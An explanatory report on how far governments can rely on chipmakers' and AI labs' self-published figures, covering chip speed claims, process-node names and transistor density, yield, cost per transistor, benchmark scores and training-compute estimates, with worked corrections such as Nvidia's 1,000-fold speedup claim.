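# Can governments rely on the progress figures that chipmakers and AI labs publish about themselves?

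## Which industry figures governments use, and what can be wrong with them

Chipmakers and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) publish figures about their own products, such as how many calculations a chip can do per second, how much power it draws, and how many exam questions a model answers correctly. Governments use these self-reported figures in export rules, power forecasts and judgements about which models are dangerous, often because they have no others. An independent measurement, by contrast, comes from a party that neither makes nor sells the product and that chose the test conditions itself.

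Governments can usually rely on a company's published figure being true, but much less on it meaning what it seems to mean. Companies seldom invent results, but they choose which results to publish and under what conditions to obtain them, and those choices usually favour the company. Officials should therefore spend little time on whether the company lied and most of their time on how it got the figure, what it left out, and whether the figure matters to their decision.

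### Decisions that rest on company figures

Export control is the clearest example of governments using industry figures. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), US officials review applications to sell AI chips to China case by case if the chips, like Nvidia's H200, stay below set limits on speed and memory bandwidth. The exporter states the chip's performance, and an independent laboratory must confirm it before shipment.

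The European Union sorts AI models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them, which developers count themselves. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, explains that above 10^25 operations the law presumes a model could pose a systemic risk. Its developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents.

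Decisions about releasing a model rely on the developer's own test results. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office began by asking the companies for information, sending the first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

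Grid planning and chip subsidies also rely on industry figures, though less formally. A grid operator planning a data centre connection years ahead can start from the power rating on the chip's data sheet. For example, 100,000 chips at 1 kilowatt each come to 100 megawatts, before cooling. A government that subsidises chip factories, as the United States does under its CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, needs to know how advanced each proposed factory is. Applicants describe this by process node, the trade name of a manufacturing generation. Names such as "3nm" no longer correspond to a physical size.

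### What the numbers on a data sheet and in a score table mean

A chip's peak performance is the most arithmetic operations per second that it could do in theory. Chipmakers can calculate it without measuring it, by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the operations each unit can complete in one tick of the chip's clock and by the number of ticks per second. Real programs do fewer operations per second, partly because the units spend time waiting for data from memory.

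The result also depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number in a calculation. FP16 means 16 bits and FP4 means 4. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less exact. Many AI chips also support sparsity, which doubles the stated speed by skipping zeros in data where the zeros follow a set pattern. A "dense" figure excludes this speedup.

Take an invented chip, the K1, that can do 1,000 trillion dense operations per second at FP16. If each halving of the bits doubles the speed, as it roughly does on chips designed for it, the K1 reaches 4,000 trillion at FP4, and 8,000 trillion at FP4 with sparsity. Whoever writes the brochure can pick any number from 1,000 to 8,000 without telling a lie. (US export rules blunt this choice with total processing performance, which multiplies dense speed by bit width and gives the K1 the same value at either precision.)

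AI labs publish tables of benchmark scores for their models, much as chipmakers publish data sheets for their chips. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds that a research community must have adopted it as a common basis for comparison. MMLU, a long-standing example, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects.

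A benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness, meaning the software, prompts, tools and budget used to run the benchmark. For a multiple-choice test, the harness is just the wording of the prompt and a routine that extracts the answer from the model's output. When the model works as an agent, with a browser or a code repository, those surroundings become part of what the test measures. Testers have not agreed on how to run or report such tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on which the US standards institute accepted comments until March 2026, says consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

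### Four faults

A figure of any of these types can have four faults. It may be false, the company may have obtained it under favourable conditions or selected it from a larger set of figures, or it may measure the wrong quantity.

The K1's data sheet would be false if it gave 1,000 trillion operations per second when the arithmetic units could complete only 800 trillion. People suspect this fault first, but it seems to be the least common. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, a July 2024 essay by Chan, a researcher who works on model evaluations, called outright fraud rare and specific claims about benchmark scores "almost always correct". A later, borderline case is the set of benchmark results Meta released with its Llama 4 models in 2025. Yann LeCun, formerly the company's chief AI scientist, said afterwards that the results "were fudged a little bit". *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford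 and Kraft, 2026) quotes the interview, in which LeCun explained that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each score may be true of some model, but a reader who assumed they all came from one model would be wrong.

A company can measure its product under favourable conditions that buyers or regulators will not meet in practice. Suppose the chipmaker's brochure lists the K1 at 900 trillion operations per second. Its engineers measured this accurately in the laboratory, by repeating one large multiplication on a chip cooled with chilled water. In a customer's data centre, running the customer's programs, the K1 reaches 450 trillion, which is also an accurate measurement.

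OpenAI's 2024 announcement of its GPT-4o model is a real example on a smaller scale. The company reported an MMLU score of 88.7% after prompting the model to reason step by step before answering, but compared it with rivals' scores from tests without that prompting. Chan reports that GPT-4o scored 87.2% when tested the same way as its rivals. Its lead over Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which scored 86.8%, was therefore 0.4 points rather than the 1.9 the announcement suggested. OpenAI's caption mentioned the step-by-step prompting but did not make clear that the other models were tested without it.

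*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results and checked which of them came with the basic settings needed to rerun the test. For 180 pairings of a model with a benchmark, both the developer and an outside party had reported a score. The outside parties had documented only 16.6% of those settings on average, and the developers had documented none.

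Companies can also publish only their best results, which requires no special test conditions. The K1's makers time ten programs on the new chip and on its predecessor. Two programs run 2.8 times as fast on the new chip and the other eight run 1.2 times as fast, an average gain of about 1.5 times. In the brochure, the makers advertise the chip as "up to 2.8 times faster" and name only the two fastest programs.

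The choice of competitor to compare against has the same effect. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model's scores with those OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 a year earlier. Chan looked up the newer GPT-4 Turbo and found that it beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. Chan did not think Anthropic's choice unreasonable, and a footnote in Anthropic's report acknowledged that others had measured higher scores for GPT-4. From using the models, Chan agreed that Opus was slightly better, but the comparison was weaker evidence for this than it appeared.

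AI developers commonly reuse old scores for rival models. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) sampled 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Developers copied comparison scores from other reports in 22 of them and reran the rival models under one setup in 8.

The last fault is that a figure measures the wrong quantity. This is the hardest fault to spot from the number itself, because the number may be true, typical and complete. Suppose the K1 draws 1,000 watts for its 1,000 trillion operations per second, and its predecessor drew 700 watts for 350 trillion. The chipmaker correctly announces that energy efficiency has doubled. A grid planner who therefore expects demand to fall will be short of power, because a hall of 10,000 chips now needs 10 megawatts instead of 7.

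The gap between the number and what it is meant to measure is wider for AI benchmarks, since nobody has a unit for "reasoning" or "safety". Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half either used a contested definition of the ability they tested or did not define it, and the makers of somewhat less than half gave no argument or evidence that the tasks measured that ability.

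Scores can also mislead if the test questions have leaked into a model's training data, because they then partly measure memory. Wohnig and colleagues cite audits that found overlaps of more than 45% on question-answering benchmarks, and an experiment in which GPT-4 filled in hidden MMLU answers in 57% of cases, well above chance. Both findings concern old public tests. The usual remedy is a held-out test, whose tasks the developers never see, but its value depends on who holds it. In December 2024, OpenAI advertised its o3 model partly on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems made by the research institute Epoch AI. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, that the two organizations had agreed to keep the partnership quiet until then, and that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

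### Which way the error runs

The direction of a slant in a published figure depends on what the publisher stands to gain. A company has reason to overstate a figure that helps sell its product and to understate one that brings a legal duty. Both incentives apply to the K1's peak performance, because 8,000 trillion looks better in a brochure but a low number helps in getting an export licence. It is therefore worth checking whether a company's advertising matches its filings.

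Training compute shows how little pushing it can take. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a developer estimate it from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak performance and U their utilisation, the share of peak performance that the training run achieved. Suppose a developer ran 10,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the Commission's value for Nvidia's H100. The presumption of systemic risk applies if utilisation was 40%, which gives a total of 1.03 × 10^25 operations, but not if it was 35%, which gives 0.90 × 10^25. The developer's own logs are the best evidence of which total is right, and the Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%.

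Erben and colleagues name two main worries about compliance, which are that a developer under-reports a training run or never declares it at all. To detect under-reporting, they propose that the regulator compare the hardware estimate with a second one, derived from the size of the model and the amount of training data, and treat an implausible gap, of more than tenfold, as evidence of non-compliance. This check would catch gross concealment, but it would miss a developer who under-reports utilisation by five percentage points, which is all that the developer in the example needs to do.

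The design of a rule can also reverse the incentive. One option that Erben and colleagues discuss is to set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run, so that it moves with the industry. They warn that leading laboratories might then time or shape their disclosures to influence it. A laboratory that wanted a higher threshold would have a reason to announce a large number.

Companies have the same incentive to report low results on danger tests, with or without a statute. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five stages of making a biological weapon. Experts with access to the model did better at all five stages and students at three, yet the company reported no statistically significant effect. It had treated the stages as five unrelated tests and corrected for this by making the threshold for significance five times stricter. Chan argues that the stages were parts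 of one task and that the experts' combined gains were significant. The correction is standard and Chan's account contains no evidence of a motive, but this defensible choice of method still moved the result in the direction that suited the company.

How hard the testers try matters even more, because a model will look safe if they make little effort to draw out a dangerous ability. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports on their tests for chemical and biological risk. It found that the whole industry gave weak documentation of, among other things, the conditions under which testers drew out the models' abilities.

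### The case for trusting the companies

Companies nevertheless have some strong reasons to report accurately. A customer that orders tens of thousands of chips will time its own programs on them, and would complain if the K1 did 800 trillion operations where the contract promised 1,000 trillion. Rivals run their own tests too, and any graduate student with enough hardware can test an open-weight model. Companies also publish new figures every few months and want people to believe the next ones, so they have reputations to protect; critics were still citing Llama 4 more than a year after its release. A company that makes materially false statements to investors in the United States also risks penalties from the securities regulator and lawsuits from shareholders.

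Companies can publish inflated claims without meaning to deceive. Chan points out that measuring a model is difficult, and that comparing it with another company's model is even harder when that company updates its model without notice.

These pressures are consistent with the evidence that false figures are rare, but they do much less to prevent the other faults. A rival who repeats the K1 test with chilled water and one large multiplication will also get 900 trillion, and a shareholder would have little basis to sue over a true score with a footnote.

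Re-testing is also rarer than people who make this argument suppose, at least in public. Reuel and colleagues collected scores for nearly 50,000 pairings of a model with a benchmark, and 98.2% of the pairings had a score from only one party, often one other than the developer. The share scored only by the developer was highest for agent benchmarks (15.1%) and very low for safety benchmarks (0.8%). Many of the 5,816 models in the collection are obscure, and the leading ones surely get more scrutiny. But Türkoğlu found a third-party evaluation in only 8 of the 40 reports.

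When several organisations publish a score on the same measure, the scores often disagree. Reuel and colleagues found 181 such cases, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. They did not account for chance variation, and different test harnesses can produce gaps of that size even when nobody has made a mistake. An official who has only one of the scores cannot tell whether the others are lower.

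Re-testing a figure also requires access to what it describes. A customer can test a chip directly or send questions to a released model. To check how many operations a finished training run used, or what an unreleased model can do, outsiders depend on the access that the company grants or the law compels.

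## Checking claims about chip-manufacturing processes

Outsiders can check some of a company's claims about its manufacturing process without the company's help. They buy a phone or laptop that contains a chip made with that process, remove the chip, cut through it and measure its transistors under an electron microscope. This method, which the industry calls a teardown, works quite well for checking claims about size. It cannot show how many chips the factory discarded or what the good ones cost to make, so officials depend on the company or on rumour for those figures.

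### Process names and physical sizes

Manufacturing processes were originally named after the size, in nanometres (nm), of the smallest feature a factory could print. Each new generation shrank that feature by about 30%, which halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5). Martins and Kobylinska, in *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*, say the names stopped matching the feature size at the 22nm and 28nm generation. Manufacturers have since kept multiplying the number in the name by about 0.7, from 14 to 10, 7, 5, 3 and 2, while the transistors shrank more slowly. In the "5nm" process of TSMC, the largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), the gates that switch neighbouring transistors sit 51 nm apart.

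Process names are not comparable between companies. Intel's 10nm process fits about 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, and TSMC's 7nm process fits about 91 million. Even within one company, one name can cover different processes. TSMC has two main versions of its 3nm process, and the later one, N3E, is typically less dense, according to *Apple iPhone News* by TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart and sells its findings. Patel and Ahmad's *TSMC’s 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (2022) adds that N3E's memory cells are exactly the same size as those in the 5nm process.

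The first chips sold as "4nm" had transistors no smaller than those in 5nm chips. Gwennap recounts in *Nanometer Nonsense*, a TechInsights editorial, that Samsung had promised 4nm production for late 2021 and that TSMC brought its own 4nm process, N4, forward by two quarters to keep up. TechInsights took apart TSMC's first 4nm chip, designed by MediaTek, and found that its critical dimensions were the same as in TSMC's 5nm products. Samsung's first 4nm chip, a Qualcomm phone processor, also matched Samsung's 5nm process.

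Gwennap calls TSMC's claim a sham. Patel and Ahmad are more charitable. They say TSMC let customers move to N4 either by keeping the 5nm design rules, which was cheap and quick, or by reworking the chip to make it about 6% smaller. MediaTek kept the 5nm rules. If they are right, the label described the production line correctly, but a government that paid extra for a "4nm" factory would have gained at most about 6% in density, and possibly none.

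### The density of TSMC's 5nm process

Transistor density is a better measure of a process than its name, but companies' density claims need checking too. The best-documented case is TSMC's 5nm process, N5. In 2018 TSMC said that N5 would have about 1.8 times the logic density of its 7nm process, N7, and its later statements ranged from 1.7 to 1.84. It published no dimensions. Journalists and analysts multiplied the ratio by known densities for N7 and got figures such as 171 million transistors per square millimetre. ASML, which supplies chip factories with lithography machines, later showed a slide that put the figure above 180 million.

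Angstronomics, a website that analyses chip processes, worked out the density from measurements in 2022. It used a formula that Mark Bohr of Intel had promoted. Designers assemble logic from small ready-made circuits called standard cells, which sit in rows of equal height, and the formula averages the density of a small cell and a large one:

density = 0.6 × 4 / (3 × G × H) + 0.4 × 32 / (19 × G × H)

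Here G is the gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next, and H is the cell height. The small cell has 4 transistors and is 3 gate pitches wide, while the large one has 32 transistors and is 19 gate pitches wide.

Angstronomics measured G and H from two electron-microscope images of Apple's A15 phone chip, which the teardown firm System Plus Consulting had published with scale bars in a sample report. The gate pitch (G) was 51 nm and the cell height (H) averaged 210 nm. The small cell measures 153 by 210 nm, which gives a density of 124.5 MTr/mm², and the large one measures 969 by 210 nm, which gives 157.3 MTr/mm². The weighted average is 0.6 × 124.5 + 0.4 × 157.3 = 137.6 MTr/mm².

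N7 has a gate pitch of 57 nm and cells 240 nm high. It also needs one more gate pitch per cell to separate neighbours, so the widths become 4 and 20, and the formula gives 90.6. N5 is therefore 1.52 times as dense as N7, and the circulating figure of 171 was 24% too high. For 171 to be right, N5's cells would have to be about 180 nm high with a gate pitch of 48 nm. That height is 30 nm less than the measured one, and it is hard to misread a height by that much on an image with a scale bar.

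Apple's figures for the A14, the first N5 chip, had suggested the same thing in 2020. Apple announced 11.8 billion transistors, and the chip measures about 88 mm², so its average density is 134 MTr/mm². This check is rougher, because a whole chip also contains memory and analogue circuits that the formula leaves out. But the average density of phone processors had tracked the formula closely in earlier generations, and none of the later N5 chips that Angstronomics looked at reached 171 MTr/mm² either.

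TSMC had never based its claim on this formula. It calculated its ratio by laying out a complete processor core, Arm's Cortex-A72, on both processes and comparing the areas. That is a defensible measure, and Angstronomics accepts that it is closer to real use than a calculation from two idealised cells. The formula also has weaknesses, since it comes from a competitor of TSMC and assumes the same cell widths at every company. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, the economist Flamm (2021) calls Intel's version "entirely theoretical", because real designs need extra space between cells for wiring.

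Designers can make the same Cortex-A72 core small and slow or large and fast, so its area on each process depends on the speed they choose. TSMC could therefore choose which layouts to compare. Patel and Ahmad wrote that TSMC "lied", but the evidence doesn't establish that, because the ratio may well have been true of the layouts TSMC compared. The more likely problems are that TSMC chose favourable conditions and that its ratio was the wrong measure for anyone who wanted to know transistor density.

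Officials cannot correct for this with a standard discount, because its size varies between generations. TSMC used the same method for its next generation, N3E, but Angstronomics found the ratio much closer to the change in cell size, which put N3E at about 215 MTr/mm².

The densest logic cells also make up only part of a chip. According to a calculation on the SemiWiki forum, on-chip memory became only 1.29 times as dense from N7 to N5. Fast processors also often use larger cells. For N5's high-performance cells, the formula gives 92.3 MTr/mm², which Angstronomics notes is about the average density of Nvidia's H100. For a government interested in AI chips, 92 would have been a more accurate figure than 137.6 or 171.

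### The 2nm generation

TSMC, Samsung and Intel all now have a 2nm-class process in production. Martins and Kobylinska quote TechInsights' estimates of logic density as about 313 MTr/mm² for TSMC's N2, 238 for Intel's 18A and 231 for Samsung's SF2. These estimates rely less on measurement than the N5 result does. Jones (2025) explained in *IEDM 2025*, before any of the chips were on sale, that TechInsights had measured TSMC's and Samsung's 3nm processes and taken the improvement to 2nm from the companies' announcements. For Intel, it estimated the dimensions itself. Analysts arrived at the figure of 171 in the same way as the TSMC and Samsung estimates, by multiplying a known density by a manufacturer's ratio.

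TSMC says N2 is 1.15 times as dense as N3E for a chip that is half logic, 30% memory and 20% analogue, and up to 1.2 times as dense for logic alone, according to Tom's Hardware. TechInsights put N2 at 313 MTr/mm², so by those ratios it must have put N3E at roughly 260 to 270, whereas Angstronomics put it at 215. The two evidently count differently. An official who compared Angstronomics' figure for N3E with TechInsights' figure for N2 would find a 46% improvement that nobody has claimed. Estimates for Intel's 18A vary as well. PC Gamer gave the consensus as about 185, which places Intel behind Samsung instead of slightly ahead.

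Teardowns of 2026 products have begun to replace these estimates. TechInsights took the Exynos 2600, Samsung's first 2nm chip, out of a Galaxy S26+ phone. TechInsights' *2nm Semiconductor Process Comparison* (2026) describes SF2 as more like an evolution of Samsung's 3nm process, SF3, than a step change. The gains over SF3 that TrendForce reports from the Korean press were already modest, at 12% in performance and 25% in power efficiency.

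Apple announced its 2nm phone chip, the A20 Pro, in September 2026. Schilling (2026) reported in *Apple A20 Pro* that the chip is the same size as its 3nm predecessor but contains more circuitry. That is consistent with a denser process, but calculating the density also requires the number of transistors. The A14 check was possible only because Apple had announced that number, and Wccftech noted that Apple gave none for its A18 chips.

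TSMC also discloses less than it used to. Jones complains that its conference paper on N2 gave no pitches or memory cell size, and that its graphs had no real units. An earlier version of the paper included a graph of power efficiency that is missing from the final one. Jones read a 55% gain over 3nm from that graph, while the announced power reduction was 30%. Using 30% less power for the same work means doing 43% more work per watt, which may account for some of the gap, but the rest is unexplained.

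### What a teardown takes

How long a check takes depends on how closely the chip is examined. Apple's iPhone 17 phones went on sale on 19 September 2025, and within a week AppleInsider had published photographs of their A19 chip taken by ChipWise, a firm that images chips. TechInsights published its *Apple A19 Pro SoC (TSMC N3P) Floorplan Analysis* (2025), a study of the chip's layout, on 10 December. Its *Apple A19 Pro SoC (TSMC N3P) CPU1 SoC Design Analysis* (2026), which covers the individual standard cells, followed on 4 May, more than seven months after the phones went on sale. Laboratories can also test single transistors electrically, as in TechInsights' *Samsung Exynos 2600 (2nm SF2) Transistor Characterization* (2026), which reports properties such as leakage current.

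TechInsights sells its detailed analyses by subscription and does not list their prices, so a government has to ask for a quote. The chip costs no more than the phone that contains it. The main expenses are the microscopes and the people who can interpret the images. Only a few firms sell this work, including TechInsights and System Plus, which is now part of Yole Group. A national laboratory or university with a good electron microscope could still do a check like the one on N5, which needed two images and a page of arithmetic.

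Teardowns can also confirm a manufacturer's claims. TechInsights' *Samsung SF3 (2nd Gen 3nm GAA) in Exynos W1000 Processor Confirmed* did so for Samsung's second 3nm process. Teardowns can also identify which factory made a chip, which matters for export controls. TechInsights traced the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone to a process of the Chinese foundry SMIC. The question of who made the chip also arose with Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chip.

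The main limitation is that the product must already be on sale. TSMC made its density claim for N5 in 2018, the first phones with N5 chips appeared in 2020, and Angstronomics published its correction in 2022. A ministry deciding on a subsidy before the factory exists has no chip to cut open. It can, however, write cell height and gate pitch into the contract instead of a process name, and check them when the first chips arrive.

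### Yield

Yield is the share of the chips on a silicon wafer that work. Analysts cannot measure it with a teardown, because the chips that failed were never sold.

TSMC has published no yield for N2. MacRumors (2025) reported analyst Ming-Chi Kuo's estimate of well above 60–70% in trial production, and Martins and Kobylinska mention unconfirmed estimates of 70–80% for early mass production. For Samsung's SF2, SamMobile (2026) relayed a Korean report in January that yield had passed 50%, TechInsights estimated 50–60% in July, and another report in August gave about 60%. These figures agree fairly well, but they may come from the same few sources. Rumours can also be very wrong. In early 2025, reports put the yield of Intel's 18A at 10%, but two sources told Jones it was much higher.

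Jones also asked how big the chip in that report was, and a yield figure means little without the chip's size. Suppose a process leaves 0.3 fatal defects per square centimetre, scattered at random. The chance that a chip with an area of A cm² has none is e^(−0.3 × A). The same process would then have a yield of 74% for a 1 cm² phone processor and 9% for an 8 cm² AI chip. In practice, manufacturers salvage many large chips by switching off the defective parts and selling the chips as a cheaper model, so yield also depends on what they count as working.

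The yields that companies publish usually come from test circuits. TSMC reported an average yield above 80% for its N2 process on a 256-megabit memory array. Even at the density of TSMC's old 7nm process, such an array would cover only about 10 mm², a ninth of the area of Apple's A14. Jones considers the result impressive, and it is good evidence that the process basically works, but it is not the yield of a product. The factory's wafer records contain the product yield, and a government that is paying for the factory can ask to see them.

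### Cost per transistor

Companies and governments often justify a new process by saying that it makes transistors cheaper. Flamm breaks the cost down as follows:

cost per transistor = processing cost per mm² of good silicon × mm² of silicon per transistor

A teardown can supply the second factor. The first depends on yield and on what the factory spends per wafer, which companies keep confidential. Outsiders know little even about wafer prices. Before 3nm production began, customers told TechInsights to expect $20,000 to $25,000 per wafer, but the firm later worked out from TSMC's accounts that the volume price was thousands of dollars below $20,000. A later rumour put the price of an N2 wafer at $30,000, which TechInsights also thinks is too high. If the price rose from $20,000 to $30,000 for 1.15 times the density, each transistor would cost 30% more.

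Intel is one of the few companies that have published their cost per transistor over time, in graphs it showed investors in 2012 and 2015. Flamm read the values off both graphs and set the cost at the 90nm process to 100 in each.

| Process (first product) | Intel's 2012 series | Intel's 2015 series |
|---|---|---|
| 90nm (2004) | 100 | 100 |
| 65nm (2006) | 49 | 71 |
| 45nm (2007) | 28 | 50 |
| 32nm (2010) | 18 | 36 |
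| 22nm (2012) | 11 | 26 |
| 14nm (2014) | – | 16 |

In the 2012 series, the fall in costs slowed markedly, from about 30% a year at first to 18% a year from 2007 on. In the 2015 series, costs fell by 13 to 18% a year up to 2012 and then by 19%, so progress seems to be speeding up. Most of the difference comes from Intel's revision of its oldest figures. Flamm thinks Intel probably changed its definition, from transistors counted on actual chips to a theoretical area per transistor. Flamm also finds it odd that this area shrank by the same 38% at each of five generations, which looks more like a trend line than a set of measurements.

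Intel's forecast for its next process did not hold either. It expected 10nm to cut the cost per transistor by another 41% in about 2017, but the first products came at the end of 2019. Even if the cut was as large as promised, Flamm calculates, the delay reduced it to 9.7% a year. (Flamm gives the planned rate as 21% a year, but the dates in the same table imply about 15%.)

Price data from outside Intel fit a slowdown better. Flamm built an index of Intel's list prices for desktop processors, adjusted for features such as speed and number of cores. It fell by about 50% a year from 2001 to 2004, by 35% a year from 2006 to 2009 and by 3.5% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014. The decline in the official US price index for microprocessors slowed just as sharply, as did the decline in shop prices, which Flamm could follow until 2010. But Intel set out to raise its profit margins from 2010, when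 its rival AMD was weak, so its costs may have continued to fall while it kept the savings.

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2018) dispute that the decline in prices slowed. Using the same list prices, they found that prices fell by about 42% a year in both 2000–04 and 2009–13. They counted only each chip's first year on sale, because Intel might discount older models without changing the list price, and they adjusted for quality with benchmark scores alone. Flamm replies that Sawyer and So (2017) also used only early prices but found a far smaller decline once they accounted for other features of the chips. His reply is persuasive, but nobody outside the industry has the prices that large computer makers actually paid.

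Intel's cost figures may also have been right for Intel but a poor guide to other companies' costs. Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, which buy their chips from foundries, complained publicly after 2012 that their transistors had stopped getting much cheaper. One reason is that each chip design needs its own set of masks, which cost at most $700,000 at 130nm and at least $10 million at 14nm. Intel could spread that cost over hundreds of millions of processors a year. A country planning a small production line for specialised chips cannot, so it should not base its budget on an industry leader's cost per transistor.

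Public data on chip prices and manufacturing costs have since become scarcer. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped publishing its microprocessor price index in April 2015, apparently to protect confidential information. Flamm (2017) described US public data on chip prices as "non-existent" in slides for a talk. Intel seems to have published no new figures on its manufacturing costs since late 2017.

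## Checking claims about how fast AI chips improve

In 2024 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's AI chips had become 1,000 times faster in eight years. Both speeds behind the claim match Nvidia's published figures, but they are for different kinds of arithmetic. For the same kind of arithmetic, the newer chip is about 130 times faster. Anyone with the two data sheets can make this correction in a few minutes.

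The correction matters most in forecasts, because growth rates compound. The claim implies growth of about 138% a year, which would make chips 76 times as fast after another five years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found growth of 62% a year, which would make them 11 times as fast over the same period.

### The 1,000-fold claim, step by step

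Huang compared two graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI computing. The P100 of 2016 has a peak performance of 19 trillion floating-point operations per second (TFLOPS), and the Blackwell B200 of 2024 reaches 20,000 TFLOPS. IoT World Today repeated both speeds in a sentence that left out the precision of the calculations. The P100's speed is for 16-bit numbers (FP16), as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, and the B200's is for 4-bit numbers (FP4) with sparsity, a technique that skips some calculations involving zeros.

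| Speed used for 2024 | TFLOPS | Gain over 2016 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 with sparsity, as announced | 20,000 | 1,053-fold | 139% |
| FP4, dense | 10,000 | 526-fold | 119% |
| FP16, dense | 2,500 | 132-fold | 84% |
| FP16, dense, per piece of silicon | 1,250 | 66-fold | 69% |

The yearly rate is the eighth root of the gain, minus one. (Del Sozzo and colleagues give 138% for the first row.)

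Excluding sparsity halves the advertised speed. Sparsity only works if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, so a developer has to set half of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to zero and then retrain the model. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, complained in 2025 that Nvidia's headline speeds assume a feature "which no one uses".

A chip's 16-bit speed is usually a quarter of its 4-bit speed. Epoch AI lists exactly 2,500 TFLOPS for the Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 systems, but 2,200 for the plain B200 and 21 for a faster version of the P100. Comparing the plain B200 with the faster P100 gives the smallest gain, which is 105-fold, or 79% a year.

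Looking up a chip's 16-bit speed is safer than dividing its 4-bit speed by four. Blackwell Ultra, the 2025 version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, does 14,000 TFLOPS at dense FP4, a 4-bit format. A quarter of that is 3,500, but Epoch AI lists the chip's 16-bit speed as 2,500, the same as for the chip in the GB200, because Nvidia sped up only the 4-bit arithmetic.

The last row of the table is more debatable. The P100 is one piece of silicon, or die, while the B200 joins two, each about as large as chip factories can print. Both dies come in one package, so the doubling is real per package, but it is weak evidence of better technology because Nvidia achieved it by using more silicon. Chips have also become more expensive. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300, a Blackwell Ultra product, has about 200 times the total processing performance of the P100 but costs 5.5 times as much after inflation, a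 37-fold gain per dollar.

Huang's choice of starting year also made progress look faster. The P100 belongs to the last generation without tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers in one step. Its 2017 successor, the V100, has tensor cores and reaches about 120 TFLOPS at FP16. From the V100 to Blackwell, 16-bit performance rose 21-fold in seven years, or 54% a year, compared with 84% a year when starting from the P100.

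### Nvidia's own breakdown

Nvidia had published the ingredients of such claims before Huang's speech. Merritt, in *Heeding Huang’s Law*, a post on the company's blog, reported a 2023 talk in which Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, took apart an earlier claim of a 1,000-fold gain in a decade:

16 × 12.5 × 2 × 2.5 = 1,000

Shorter number formats contributed a factor of 16, more complex instructions 12.5, sparsity 2 and better manufacturing 2.5. Nvidia moved from a 28nm process to a 5nm one over that decade, and the 2.5-fold gain from manufacturing works out to less than 10% a year.

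Dally (2026) gave more detail in a talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, published in June 2026. The process names suggest a sevenfold improvement from 28nm to 4nm. Dally put the real gain in performance per watt at threefold, and noted that the spacing of the chip's metal wires had shrunk by slightly less than that. A government that subsidises a chip factory should therefore not expect a new process to bring anything like the speedups in Nvidia's presentations.

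Complex instructions save energy by cutting overhead. Before calculating, a chip has to fetch and decode an instruction and collect the numbers. By Dally's estimate, this takes about 30 picojoules, while one multiplication and addition takes about 1.5, so the overhead on Nvidia's older chips was 20 times the useful work. A tensor core does 128 operations with one instruction, and on current chips the overhead is about 11% of the useful work. Nvidia cannot repeat this gain, because removing the remaining overhead would save only about a tenth of the energy.

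In the same talk, Dally claimed a 5,000-fold gain in 12 years, from about 4 TFLOPS in 2012 to 20,000 with Blackwell. He credited 3-fold to manufacturing, 32-fold to number formats, 2-fold to sparsity and 2-fold to the second die, which leaves about 13-fold for instructions. He said "we kind of cheated a little bit" with the second die, and later told a questioner that the overall gain was "really 2,500".

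The corrections from the table also apply here. The 2012 chip had no 16-bit hardware and did its AI work at FP32, so its 4 TFLOPS is a fair starting point for 16-bit work. Blackwell's 2,500 TFLOPS at dense FP16 is 625 times as much, which is growth of 71% a year, or 61% a year per die.

Dally's factor for number formats is larger than this correction implies. If each halving of the number of bits doubled the speed, going from 32 bits to 4 would give only an 8-fold gain. Dally bases his factor on energy, and a multiplication with half as many bits needs only about a quarter of the energy, because every bit of one number is multiplied by every bit of the other. Dividing the 5,000-fold gain by his factors for formats, sparsity and the second die leaves a 39-fold gain in 12 years, or 36% a year.

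### A law without a fixed definition

Journalists named this kind of progress "Huang's law", after Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The Chip Letter, a newsletter on the chip industry, traces the idea to a 2018 speech in which Huang said Nvidia's GPUs had sped up molecular simulations 25-fold in five years. Nvidia has since changed the claim almost every time it has repeated it. Huang made the most extreme version in his 2025 speech at COMPUTEX, the Taiwanese trade fair where he had also made the 1,000-fold claim. According to Electronic Specifier's *NVIDIA outlines future of AI factories at COMPUTEX 2025 keynote*, that version was about a system of 72 GPUs that Nvidia presents as one giant GPU.

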